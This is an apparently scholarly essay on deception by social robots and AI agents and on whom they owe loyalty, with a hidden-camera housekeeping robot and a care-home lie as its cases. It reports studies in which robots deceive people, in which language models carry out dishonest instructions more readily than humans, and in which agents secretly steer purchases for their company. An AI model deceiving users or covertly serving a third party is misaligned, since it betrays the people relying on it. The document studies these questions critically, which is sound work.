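Danaher offers a reason why concealed abilities might be worse than other deceptions. He starts from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. In a thin relation, as in a purchase, both sides get something and a contract sets out most of what they owe each other. Friends and relatives have a thick relation, with a shared history, a sense of belonging and a duty to protect each other's interests. Betrayal gives a person good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant,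 and it typically involves a third party, such as the lover in an affair.

Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with some robots. Companies market robots as companions and carers, and a robot that spends its days with someone and reacts to them can build a history with them. If the robot conceals an ability and uses it against that person's interests, it betrays them. An appeal to the greater good might excuse an ordinary deception, but Danaher thinks it can't override the duty of loyalty so easily. He accepts that other robots, such as a robot barista, may stay in a thin relation with their customers, in which case contracts and user agreements would set most of their duties.

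The argument depends on his view that a robot's outward signs of affection can be genuine, because if they were all fake, there would be no real relationship to betray. Sætra objects that people infer a robot's hidden states from its surface behaviour (summarised in Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, 2025). On this view, a false show of feeling can be a betrayal as much as a hidden camera can.

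Some of the experimental results fit the betrayal argument, but a simpler explanation is that people hate being secretly filmed where they sleep, whoever does it. Readers condemned the filming most, and most of them thought a third party was behind it. Rosero and colleagues suggest that readers may have experienced the filming as a betrayal. But Alex has only just arrived at the house, and the robot does nothing for Alex except clean. The two share no history, so by Danaher's criteria the robot is closer to the barista than to a companion. Readers therefore disapproved most strongly when the robot had hardly any relationship with the person it deceived.

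An early pilot for the experiment gives this explanation some support. Some readers saw versions of the stories with a human in place of the robot. Of the 56 who read about a human housekeeper secretly filming, 33 called the behaviour deceptive, compared with 39 of the 56 who read about the robot. The difference was not statistically significant. Readers did not rate their approval, so they might still have thought worse of one housekeeper than the other.

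The gap in the pilot was larger for the lie to Maria. When a robot told it, 40 of 56 readers called it deceptive, compared with 23 of 55 when a human told it. Danaher thinks the same moral rules should apply to both. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and informed consent, suggests that people might still expect more honesty from a robot because they assume it looks up its facts online and is less likely to be wrong than a person relying on memory. It's unclear whether this explains the pilot result, since a person can know that Maria's husband is dead without looking it up.

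To test the betrayal argument properly, researchers could put the same hidden camera in a robot that somebody met that afternoon and in one that has lived with that person for two years. If people object to betrayal, they should condemn the second robot more. If they didn't, Danaher could still maintain his position, because his argument is about what people ought to think, and he points out that studies of attitudes only describe what they do think. For the same reason, the readers' disapproval of the filming can't prove him right.

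### People whom a robot has deceived in person

The readers judged deceptions that had happened to somebody else, whereas Esposito and colleagues reviewed experiments in which robots deceived the participants themselves. Their searches, which ended in early 2024, found 16 studies with 2,663 participants, 1,565 of them in a single study. The reviewers couldn't combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

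The review sorts deceptions partly by who benefits. People lost trust in robots that deceived them for the robot's own advantage. In one experiment with 14 adults, a robot denied its mistake and blamed its human partner. The participants then gave it fewer tokens in a game that measured trust and rated it as less kind and responsible.

Deceptions meant to help the participants had better results. One robot made a happy gesture at older adults during a mental and physical exercise, even when their answers were wrong. The adults performed no better or worse than with truthful feedback, but the task seemed to burden them less. Another robot claimed to be excited about exercising with people, and they did more repetitions than with a robot that made no social conversation. Most participants found the deception acceptable or didn't think the robot was deceptive.

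People also lost trust in robots whose deception helped nobody, so a loss of trust doesn't by itself show that people care whom a deception benefits. A robot that gave wrong suggestions in a memory card game lost people's trust, and so did one that lied about the presence of police in a driving simulation. Helpful deception could also reduce trust, depending on when it happened. In a game with 24 students, a robot secretly evened out the wins between players in one round and played honestly in another. Trust fell when the honest round came first and rose when it came second.

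The reviewers' categories are also poorly suited to deceptions that benefit a deployer. They mainly separate deceptions that benefit the robot from those that benefit the person it interacts with, so a robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors counts as serving itself, although it presumably gains nothing from winning. Esposito and colleagues themselves regard robots as instruments and hold their developers responsible. But few of the experiments they reviewed gave a landlord, shop or care home anything to gain, so this research can't show how people react when they discover that a robot has been working for someone else.

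The reviewers also found little research on concealment. In what seems to be the experiment closest to the hidden-camera case, a robot moved slowly at first and then much faster than the 20 participants had expected, and they felt outwitted. But briefly hiding a robot's top speed affects a person much less than filming them throughout a holiday.

### Enjoying a deception and trusting the robot less

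People can lose trust in a robot even when it deceives them for their own amusement. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that imitates street vendors who hold out a cone and snatch it away before the customer can take it. The arm held an imitation cone on a rod and tracked the customer's hand. It used five tricks to keep the cone out of reach, such as swinging it away in a wide arc at the last moment, and then offered the cone again.

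Ninety-one people took part, though an equipment failure lost one person's data. Each participant got one straight handover and one with tricks, in random order, and nobody told them about the tricks beforehand. They enjoyed the tricks, found them engaging, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. But they also rated it as less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent, and they felt less safe. Reliability and safety ratings fell by about as much as enjoyment rose. Results were much the same for shorter and longer routines, and people who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who didn't.

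The participants saw this deception as it happened and had fun, but they still thought the robot was less well-intentioned toward them. People may therefore approve of a deception because it benefits them and still trust the robot less because it deceived them. Rosero and colleagues measured approval but not trust, so readers who approved of the lie to Maria might still not trust that robot to look after their own mother.

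Kim and colleagues tested a single encounter in a laboratory, so their study doesn't show whether people would tire of the tricks or trust the robot even less after repeated encounters. An ice cream seller might accept the loss of trust if the tricks brought in more money. Participants said they would pay an average of $9.87 for an ice cream after the longest routine, compared with $4.59 after a straight handover. The shorter routines made no significant difference to the price, and the answers varied so widely that the researchers advise caution.

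## Why a deployer may approve of a deception that others reject

Rosero and colleagues suggest that the people who deploy a secretly filming robot may not find it deceptive or problematic, but the researchers didn't ask any deployers.

The suggestion combines two claims. An owner might deny that the filming is deceptive, or might admit that it is and still find it acceptable. The second view is possible, since most readers called the lie to Maria deceptive, yet on average they approved of it.

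Owners who film their guests could also differ from other people because of self-selection. Someone who finds hidden cameras repugnant won't install one, so the owners who do are likely to be more tolerant of them than the average guest. A survey would then find a gap between owners and guests even if owning a house had never changed anyone's opinion of hidden cameras.

### What hosts and guests want from devices

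The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of holiday rentals, though it covers cameras, thermostats and smart speakers, not robots. *Smart Devices in Airbnbs* (Mare, Roesner and Kohno, 2020) surveyed 82 hosts and 554 guests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Both groups saw the same list of eleven kinds of data, such as noise level, number of people staying and websites guests visited. Hosts picked what they would like to monitor, and guests picked what they would not want to share.

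On average the two groups agreed. Guests accepted that hosts need to look after their property, and hosts expressed concern for guests' privacy. But 90% of guests didn't want to share their internet history, while one in five hosts (only about 16 people) wanted to see it. A guest can't tell in advance whether their host will want to. According to Dingman, who summarised the study for Indiana University, preferences differed most over cameras, motion sensors and voice assistants. The living room was the most contentious place for these devices because guests tended to consider it private and hosts had put many there.

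The survey asked people what they wanted, not what they found deceptive. It did ask about hidden cameras, but neither guests nor hosts had to judge a camera of their own. Guests rated how upset they would be to have one in their rental, and hosts rated how upset they would be if a guest installed one.

For *Well-intended but half-hearted*, Park, He and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 Airbnb or Vrbo hosts. The interviewers avoided mentioning privacy at first, but most hosts brought it up themselves. The hosts considered guests' privacy when choosing and placing devices, and they limited their monitoring during a stay. But they gave guests little control, didn't disclose every device, and rarely, if ever, reviewed or deleted the data.

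Park and colleagues explain this as a conflict between protecting the guests' privacy and protecting the property. The hosts cared about privacy, but often not enough to put it ahead of the property. Fifteen volunteers can't represent hosts in general, and some may have wanted to make a good impression, although that would make their admissions more believable. An undisclosed device, such as a smart thermostat, may be harmless, but the project's web page, Virginia Tech's *Smart home device usage in short-term rentals*, lists smart speakers in bedrooms and cameras in living rooms among the uses that concerned the researchers. Airbnb has since banned indoor cameras.

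### Who gains and who knows the purpose

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the deployer benefits from the deception and someone else is left worse off, as in the holiday house. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which Airbnb hosts showed little or no concern for guests' privacy but worried that guests might get access to the hosts' own data. If that is typical, hosts may value their own privacy as much as guests value theirs.

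Being a guest can distort judgement too. Alex goes home at the end of the week and won't have to pay for a broken window or explain a theft to an insurer. Guests may therefore underestimate the risks owners face, so a disagreement between the two doesn't by itself show that the owner is the biased one.

The owner also knows more than the guest about why the camera is there, where the recordings go and perhaps that nobody watches them unless something goes missing, so the owner may feel that nothing is hidden. A guest who discovers the lens has to guess its purpose and can't rule out the worst explanation. Mare and colleagues cite a survey of 569 people who cared more about how data would be used than about how sensitive it was. If guests think the same way, they could share the owner's standards and still condemn the camera, because only the owner knows what it is for.

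An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some readers that the owner watches the video only after a theft. If disapproval fell sharply, much of the gap would come from guests not knowing how the owner uses the video. If it barely changed, guests probably object to giving up their privacy for the owner's security, whatever the owner intends. Even a truthful explanation may not reassure them completely, since an owner could later decide to watch old recordings or sell the house and the robot together.

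### Security as a reason to hide a camera

Deployers can also appeal to a superseding norm. An owner may cite security, for example, and a care home manager may cite the residents' safety. These appeals can be sincere. The manager has good reason to take falls more seriously than a visitor would, because if a resident falls at night, her family will want an explanation from the manager.

But a norm that justifies a camera doesn't automatically justify hiding it. A visible camera can deter a burglar, and most owners would presumably rather deter a burglar than film one. An owner who cites security therefore needs another reason to hide the camera. Maria's case is different because the robot can't give her the comforting answer without misleading her.

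Secrecy helps an owner who wants to catch guests breaking the rules, since guests who know about a camera can smoke outside its view. Some hosts in Mare and colleagues' survey wanted data for roughly this purpose. Hosts can still call this security, but a guest might accept a camera meant to catch burglars and object if the same camera is used to police guests.

### Acting through a machine

A deployer may also feel less responsible for a deception that a machine carries out. Gratch and Fast (2022) argue in *The power to harm* that AI assistants give people new ways to exercise power, for example by interviewing applicants, evaluating employees or negotiating deals on their behalf. Users can tell an assistant how to behave as well as what to do, so they in effect choose its ethical values. According to Rosero and colleagues' summary, Gratch and Fast also argue that powerful people often prefer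 to do harm indirectly, because the intermediary takes some of the blame.

The students who received harsh feedback blamed a preprogrammed agent for it less than they blamed a person. Their leniency gives deployers an incentive to use a machine, but it doesn't show that deployers feel less guilty about using one.

Weaker social pressure could explain part of the effect. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023) points out that teammates normally form bonds and call out each other's transgressions, and that these checks weaken when people deal with each other through virtual assistants. An owner can make a robot film the guests just by changing a setting, but would have to ask a human housekeeper, who might refuse or at least look appalled.

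*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. According to a summary on the website Disabled World, over 80% of people cheated when they only had to set the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to give it rules. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compared delegation to a buffer that lowers a person's moral accountability.

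If this carries over to robots, the wording of a settings menu could matter. An owner who has to tick "film guests without telling them" can hardly avoid thinking about what that means, while one who chooses "maximum property protection" can leave the details to the robot and may never think about the guest. But many owners probably switch recording on knowingly, and the effect would explain less about why they approve.

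The machines in these experiments were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions, according to the summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026). Scientific American reports that general reminders about fairness and integrity had a negligible to moderate effect on language models' cheating, and that explicit bans on cheating in the particular task worked best. A robot housekeeper is therefore unlikely to refuse to film people secretly unless somebody has specifically forbidden it.

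Other experiments make the effect of delegation look less certain. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to a machine instead of a human. The evidence is weak (p = 0.098 in one analysis), and the people who delegated didn't exploit the leniency. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants often let a language model decide for them when the other person couldn't tell, yet payoffs stayed about the same. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss.

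The intermediary can also be a person. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose an agent to share out money for them tended to choose whoever gave the least away. Delegation seems to do most damage when it lets people get a selfish result without asking for it, and a robot with vague settings lets them do this. But these experiments mostly involved games and money, and none tested a robot deceiving someone in person.

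### Deceiving people for their own good

In care, a deployer may deceive somebody for that person's own benefit. A robot that could never tell a white lie might have to tell Maria every evening that her husband is dead. Isaac and Bridewell defended this kind of deception in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), a chapter on why robots need to deceive. Their defence depends on the goal the deception serves.

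Good intentions don't always persuade people, however. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State report three online surveys from early 2023 that asked what an instructor or a fellow player should do in four situations. In one, a 70-year-old is learning to sort their own pills, and false praise might keep them practising. In another, a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water. In the other two, a player of the board game Connect Four can lose on purpose or let an older adult or a child cheat.

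The first survey described a human deceiver. The second and third described a robot, and the third included videos of most of the scenes. The table shows the share of answers that accepted deception.

| Situation | Human, text (86 people) | Robot, text (82 people) | Robot, with videos (78 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
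| Connect Four, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Connect Four, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

In the pill-sorting scenario, the people who rejected all deception most often said that mistakes could be fatal. No written explanation mentioned the older adult's frustration, which is the main reason for offering false praise. Some of those who opposed letting an older adult win at Connect Four called it insulting or patronising. The researchers caution that the situations differ in more than risk, so the surveys can't prove that risk caused the difference in responses.

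*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, collected answers from 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts. The experts had to say what utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics would each recommend. When an older adult had made one mistake with the pills and a child had made one in the game, the experts were significantly stricter about deceiving the adult only under the ethics of care. When the adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row, they were stricter about deceiving the adult under every framework except social justice theory, and the lay people were stricter about it too. The exceptions may not mean much, because there were so few experts and they were often uncertain.

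The lie to Maria and the false praise for pill-sorting have different consequences, which may explain why the approval for the first seems to conflict with the pill-sorting results. Maria doesn't have to act on the false belief that her husband is coming home, but somebody who wrongly believes they can sort their pills may take the wrong dose. False praise may keep them practising, but it also hides the mistakes they need to correct, which defeats the purpose of the training.

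Dementia care has its own guidance on when to deceive. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* describes Dresser's ranking, which starts with distracting people or going along with a mistaken belief and ends with outright lies, justified only to prevent serious harm. One man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. She then expected him back and was less anxious. Carers may also tell residents that their family will be there soon, to encourage them to get dressed or clean up.

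It is harder to say whom the carers' lie serves. The resident may feel better once she is dressed, but the staff also finish their morning round sooner. Carers can sincerely believe they are lying for her sake and not notice how convenient the lie is for them. The same is true of a care home that programs a robot to tell the lie.

Residents have had little say in whether such lies are acceptable. According to the same review, most judgements come from carers and researchers, and the few studies that asked people with dementia for their views relied mainly on their reflections afterwards. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) examined 248 publications and listed opportunities and hazards separately for care recipients, care providers and society. They listed conflicts between these groups under "unsettled questions". The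 Georgia Tech surveys don't show what residents think either, because the average respondent was about 40 and was recommending how to treat somebody else.

Philosophers disagree about whether the deceiver's good intentions matter. Sorell and Draper call a robot deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking that it is a real human or animal, and they consider the deception wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate somebody into serving the deceiver's interests. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that people can be deceived even when nobody intends it. For example, some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and are prepared to give up their bed so that it can sleep well.

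The Sharkeys would judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever the deceiver intended. They don't object to every illusion, and they cite evidence that robot pets can improve vulnerable people's health and well-being. But if a robot seems to keep an older woman company, her family may decide she needs fewer visits. She may also confide in it without realising who else could learn her secrets. A care home that bought the robot out of kindness could still cause both harms.

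The drawback of the Sharkeys' approach is that somebody has to predict the effects. They admit that some of the risks they describe, such as those robot companions pose to children, are speculative, because an experiment that might harm children would be unethical. They therefore propose putting the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers, as with medicines. Robots for sensitive uses, such as the care of vulnerable older people, would stay off the market until there was convincing evidence that they improve well-being.

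Neither view clearly condemns the filming in the holiday house. The owner may only want Alex to behave normally, so it's unclear whether the filming is manipulation in Sorell and Draper's sense. If nobody ever watches the video and Alex never finds out, the Sharkeys can condemn the filming only if they count an unnoticed loss of privacy as a harm. Most of the readers who disapproved would probably count it as one.

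### Telling a justification from a rationalisation

Deployers can nearly always name some norm that supports what they want to do, so naming one proves little. To separate a real justification from a convenient one, it can help to ask whether the deployer would accept the practice in the deceived person's place, and whether the practice could continue if the deployer announced it. Both tests are old ideas in moral philosophy, not findings about robots.

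An owner can easily answer the question about changing places unfairly. One who says "I'd have nothing to hide" is imagining a guest who shares their tastes and knows what the camera is for. To answer fairly, they have to imagine not knowing who is watching. They also have to allow for guests who are more private than they are, and asking some would be safer. For instance, a host who wouldn't mind sharing their internet history should know that nine in ten guests would mind.

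Mare and colleagues' question about a guest who hides a camera is another way to reverse the roles of host and guest. A host who would be furious at that guest has to explain why the host's own hidden camera is different. The host would probably answer that it's their house. That may be a good argument, but it's about ownership and has little to do with security.

The owner could test the second question by adding a line to the listing saying that the cleaning robot records video during the stay. If bookings fell, the owner had been relying on guests not to find out, and if they didn't, the secrecy was unnecessary. Some harmless deceptions would fail if the deployer had to announce each one. Players, for example, would not enjoy winning a game if the robot had told them beforehand that it would lose on purpose. It is enough then to announce the general practice, such as by telling players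 that the robot sometimes goes easy on them.

Maria can no longer weigh up such an announcement, but a care home could explain its policy to relatives and to people in the early stages of dementia, and ask whether they would want the same treatment later. Staff could ask themselves the same question. Many people might well prefer a comforting lie to hearing repeatedly that their husband or wife has died, but far fewer would want false praise before sorting their own heart medication.

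Whether a care home could defend its robot falsely telling a resident "Your family will be here soon" could depend on why the robot says it. The home could probably defend the sentence to relatives if it calmed a frightened resident who would otherwise refuse to put on warm clothes. It would have more trouble telling them that the robot says it to residents every morning so that staff can finish by nine.

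A deployer who puts their own interests first can still pass the test. An owner might honestly not mind being filmed, disclose the filming in the listing and still find guests because every other house in the area is full. The filming would no longer be secret, but a guest with nowhere else to stay could object to it as much as before.

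## Moral and legal grounds for putting one party first

An owner who tells a guest about the filming, and wouldn't mind it in the guest's place, has been honest and consistent. But a guest with nowhere else to stay can still ask what gives the owner the right to decide. There are at least four views of whom the robot should put first. It could favor its deployer because the deployer owns it, its user because it invites the user's trust, or the most exposed people because they can't protect themselves. Or it could follow no fixed order, respecting everyone's basic rights and leaving the parties to settle the rest.

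### The deployer's right to direct the robot

The owner's case rests on three premises:

1. People may decide how to use their own property, and the robot belongs to the owner.
2. The owner paid for the robot, while the guest paid only for a week in the house.
3. The owner has to answer for any damage the robot causes, and people should control what they have to answer for.

If these premises are enough, the robot should follow the owner whenever the guest wants something else.

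The law partly supports the owner. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the robot legally has no loyalties of its own. But the owner and the guest both use the robot housekeeper, so this doesn't settle whose instrument it is when they disagree.

Agency law, which covers people who act for somebody else, gives a clearer reason to put the owner first. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agency relationship begins when two people agree that one (the agent) will act on behalf of the other (the principal) and under the principal's control. If the robot housekeeper were human, the owner would be the principal, and asking for clean towels would not make the guest one too. OpenAI's published rules for its language models similarly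 rank a deployer's instructions above a user's.

Payment is the owner's weakest ground for priority, because the guest's rent also helps pay for the robot, as a resident's fees do in a care home. Ownership is a better ground, but it gives people control over a thing, not over the people near it. Owning a drill doesn't entitle anyone to drill through a neighbour's wall, and owning a robot doesn't entitle anyone to invade Alex's privacy by filming in secret.

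The owner's responsibility for what the robot does is a reason to put the owner first that is harder to dismiss. If Alex reprogrammed the robot and it flooded the bathroom, the owner could fairly refuse to pay. But the owner can be responsible to Alex only if Alex has claims that the robot might violate, and those claims limit the owner's control. Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority never overrides the law. For example, a human housekeeper could hardly excuse hiding a camera by saying that the owner had asked for it.

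An owner can accept these limits and still have priority in most decisions. A ban on hidden cameras rules out one use of the robot without putting the guest in charge of it, and somebody still has to choose the cleaning products. Putting the owner first seems harder to defend when the owner's wishes break no rule but matter very little. If the owner has set the robot to mop at six for no particular reason, it will mop at six even when a guest wants to sleep.

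### A duty of loyalty to the user

People who would put the user first often start from professions in which clients have to trust an expert whose judgment they can't check. A patient can't easily tell whether an operation is necessary, so the surgeon has a duty to act for the patient. Lawyers call an expert with this kind of duty a fiduciary. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes a fiduciary's duty of loyalty as a duty to act in the other person's interests and not put the fiduciary's own interests or a third party's ahead of them.

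*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which are presented as helping the user but may also collect data for the company or promote its preferred sellers. The paper defines an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any remaining conflicts transparent, and puts users' interests first.

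Designers should therefore remove clear conflicts where they can and make the rest obvious to users. Users or auditors should be able to check what goals the system pursues. Preferably, users could adjust its trade-offs, such as price against privacy, and ideally the system would learn their values directly from them. Aguirre and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough by itself, because companies tend to bury it in terms nobody reads or repeat it until people ignore it.

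In a later paper, *AI Loyalty by Design* (2021), the same four researchers, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, ask "for whom does an AI system work?" They distinguish the organisations that create a system from the intermediaries that operate it and from its end users, roughly the division between maker, deployer and user.

For Lange, a duty of loyalty comes from an undertaking, open or implied, to act for someone who then reasonably relies on it. Power over someone's interests isn't enough by itself, since employers have a good deal of power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. A company can give this undertaking through design, because an assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it. Fiduciary law typically holds the company to such an undertaking even if the company denies it in the contract. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is for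 companionship or sensitive advice, if people tell it a lot about themselves, and if they use it for a long time.

Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also derives the duty from humanlike design. To the likely objection that a conversational agent is only a tool and owes no more loyalty than a hammer, Erickson replies that the agent, unlike a hammer, offers guidance on every part of a person's life and tries to build a relationship with them. In any case, the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent. Lange likewise assigns it to whoever controls the relevant decisions, so a robot's maker and deployer could each owe part of it. Danaher goes further and argues that a companion robot can itself owe loyalty.

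### Conflicts of interest that do no harm

A conflict of interest arises when somebody who is supposed to judge on another person's behalf also has a reason, such as a commission, to judge differently. This is different from a conflict of goals, in which two parties want different things.

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds one offer at $425 and another at $450, and takes the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn that it was available for $25 less. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty.

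A motive other than profit can also make an agent disloyal. In another example, an agent chooses the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches values from the agent's training. If the user never asked for this, the agent has put its developer's values ahead of the user's interest in paying less.

These buyers lose some money, but a breach of loyalty doesn't require a loss. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust funds in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade shares is also in breach, whether or not the client suffers.

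The beneficiary can't rely on a judgement that the trustee's own interest may have influenced. A good result could have been luck, and the trustee would make her next decision under the same temptation. A rule that required harm would also miss many breaches. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't usually see when an agent steers them, and that each typically loses only a little.

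Suppose a care home's robot encourages a resident to nap at three every afternoon. If the home chose that time because few staff are on duty then, she can't treat the suggestion as advice about her health, even if her doctor would have suggested the same hour.

Lange argues that a company with a conflict of interest should remove it if possible. If not, the company has to keep the conflict from influencing decisions, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who decide how the system treats users. If that fails too, it has to stop the activity. Companies can still make a profit, but they need to be careful about what they reward. Lange sees no conflict in measures of how much users benefit. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and measures tied to keeping customers or earning money from them create a conflict of interest.

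This makes one proposal from Aguirre and colleagues less convincing. They suggest tying a company's revenue to whether people use an assistant, perhaps through a subscription, instead of to what the assistant does. A subscription removes the company's reason to favour particular sellers but still gives it a reason to keep people subscribed, so the maker of a companion robot could profit if the owner never finds other company.

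### From an assistant on a phone to a robot in a shared room

Most of this work concerns software, usually an assistant that one person chose and uses alone. Only some of the reasoning applies to a robot that several people live with.

| Step in the argument for loyalty | Does it carry over to a robot in a shared room? |
|---|---|
| The company controls things that matter to the user | Yes, and they now include the user's physical safety and privacy at home |
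| The user can't check whose interests the system serves | Yes. A guest can't see where the video goes |
| Humanlike design invites trust | Yes for a companion that asks how someone slept, but only weakly for a robot that mops |
| The user comes to rely on the system over time | Often in a care home, hardly at all in a holiday house |
| The user gives it a task to carry out for them | Sometimes. A resident may ask it to order slippers, but Alex hasn't asked it for anything |
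| The user chose the system | Often not |
| There is only one user | Rarely |

Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose the duty only when an agent acts on a user's behalf with authority the user delegated. A company could then use the data it gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. This could protect a resident who orders slippers through the robot, but it wouldn't protect Alex from the filming, because Alex delegated nothing. Even this narrower duty would probably need new legislation, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users don't control the companies behind their software.

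Lange's argument covers people who use an assistant voluntarily. It leaves open whether the same reasoning applies in institutions, workplaces and situations of dependency, where many social robots are used. It would be strange if a resident of an institution had a weaker claim on a robot because nobody had asked whether she wanted it, but her claim then needs a basis other than trust she chose to give.

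### Loyalty to more than one person

Suppose two residents share a room and a robot. One asks the robot who took the money from her drawer, and it has recorded her roommate taking it. Answering would serve the woman who asked, but staying silent would serve her roommate. If loyalty to someone means never putting a third party's interests above hers, the robot can't be loyal to both women, because each is a third party to the other.

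A lawyer can often avoid this problem by turning down the second client, but the robot can't turn down the roommate, because she lives there. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that "loyalty" fits less well when a system serves a group and somebody has to combine the members' preferences. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

Trust law offers a partial answer, since trustees with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially. A similar rule would stop the care home from programming the robot to favour whichever resident pays more. It would help less with the missing money, because the robot would favour one woman by answering and the other by staying silent.

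Loyalty to a single user can also be dangerous for everyone else. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and the other with a visiting secretary-general. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

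Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own values and manners. They recognise that some users have bad values, so they suggest a minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits for advanced systems. These additions are sensible, but they protect people like the other passengers on the plane from the assistant's loyalty to its user, and don't follow from that loyalty.

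### What company and prison doctors still owe their patients

In medicine, this problem is called "dual loyalty". Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002) defines it as a conflict between a clinician's professional duties to a patient and real or perceived obligations to a third party, such as an employer, insurer or state. The project grew partly out of evidence that South African health professionals had been complicit in abuses under apartheid.

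Someone other than the patient usually pays for a company doctor, as with a robot in a care home. The 2002 edition of the International Commission on Occupational Health's *International Code of Ethics for Occupational Health Professionals* (a newer one appeared in 2014) makes workers' health the primary aim. It also requires doctors to keep workers' health data confidential, maintain full professional independence, and give employers competent and honest advice. A doctor could therefore tell an employer that the workshop is too noisy to be safe, but presumably couldn't hand over a worker's medical file to prove it.

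Prison doctors work for or alongside an administration whose main concerns are security and discipline. *Key Elements*, from the Association for the Prevention of Torture, says they nevertheless have the same obligations to patients as doctors outside. *Confidentiality in Prison Health care* applies this principle to medical confidentiality.

*A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (Suh, Robinson and Kaplan, 2025) reviews 63 studies and considers what they imply for ordinary hospitals that treat prisoners. It notes that patients in custody keep the right to refuse treatment, with exceptions such as dangerous infectious diseases and severe agitation that puts people at risk. Overriding a prisoner's refusal usually takes a court order.

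Guidance differs on how far health professionals should put the patient first. Physicians for Human Rights' *Primary loyalty to the patient* puts the patient first even when the state is the employer. Carnegie Council's *Conflicting Interests* (2001) proposes, as a narrower starting point, that health professionals must not put the state's wishes ahead of a patient's interests if doing so would violate the patient's human rights. The state's wishes could still come first in less serious cases.

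A care home could divide control over its robot similarly. Managers would decide when the robot makes its rounds and what it carries. They couldn't order it to repeat what a resident told it in confidence, give her a treatment she had refused, or record that she had eaten lunch when she hadn't. Restellini and Restellini, in *Prison-specific ethical and clinical problems*, also advise prison doctors to avoid dual roles with the same patient. By analogy, a robot that a resident confides in shouldn't also gather evidence for the home to use if her family complains.

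Even trained professionals often fail to meet these duties. Suh and colleagues describe a prisoner in hospital with an infected foot ulcer, whose doctor can't complete the examination because a guard refuses to leave the room or remove the man's ankle shackles. In one survey they cite, nearly half of the health workers reported not asking guards to leave during examinations or conversations about a patient's history, and 42% reported sharing care plans with guards without a clear justification. In another, fewer than half knew how to find the policies on caring for prisoners.

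A doctor can refuse an order, resign or complain to a professional body, but a robot can refuse only what it is programmed to refuse. A resident's protection from the home's instructions therefore depends on whether the robot's maker builds it in. Some remedies from the studies Suh and colleagues reviewed, including independent oversight and telling patients about the conflicting loyalties, could also work for robots.

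The guidance is less useful when two patients compete, because dual loyalty usually concerns one patient and an outside party. In those cases, doctors often prioritize by need. A text published by Taylor & Francis describes guidelines under which military doctors are doctors first and should treat the sick and wounded according to need, even though commanders may want to keep beds free for future casualties.

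### The people with the fewest ways out

The case for putting the most exposed people first also rests on need. Someone who can leave the building, switch off the robot or understand its settings has some protection against a bad decision. A resident who can't get out of bed has much less, so a mistake at her expense is more likely to go uncorrected. Designers should therefore give her interests priority when they conflict with those of people who can look after themselves. This argument doesn't depend on anyone having chosen or trusted the robot. It covers Maria, and also Alex, who can't cancel the booking and doesn't know about the camera.

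The Australian Institute of Occupational Hygienists (AIOH), whose members deal with health hazards at work, has used a similar principle. Its *Code of Ethics Policy* (2018) gave members a primary responsibility to workers "and others" whose health or safety might be at risk, and placed worker health above commercial interests. The institute has since replaced that edition, and its current code, AIOH (2026), took effect in August.

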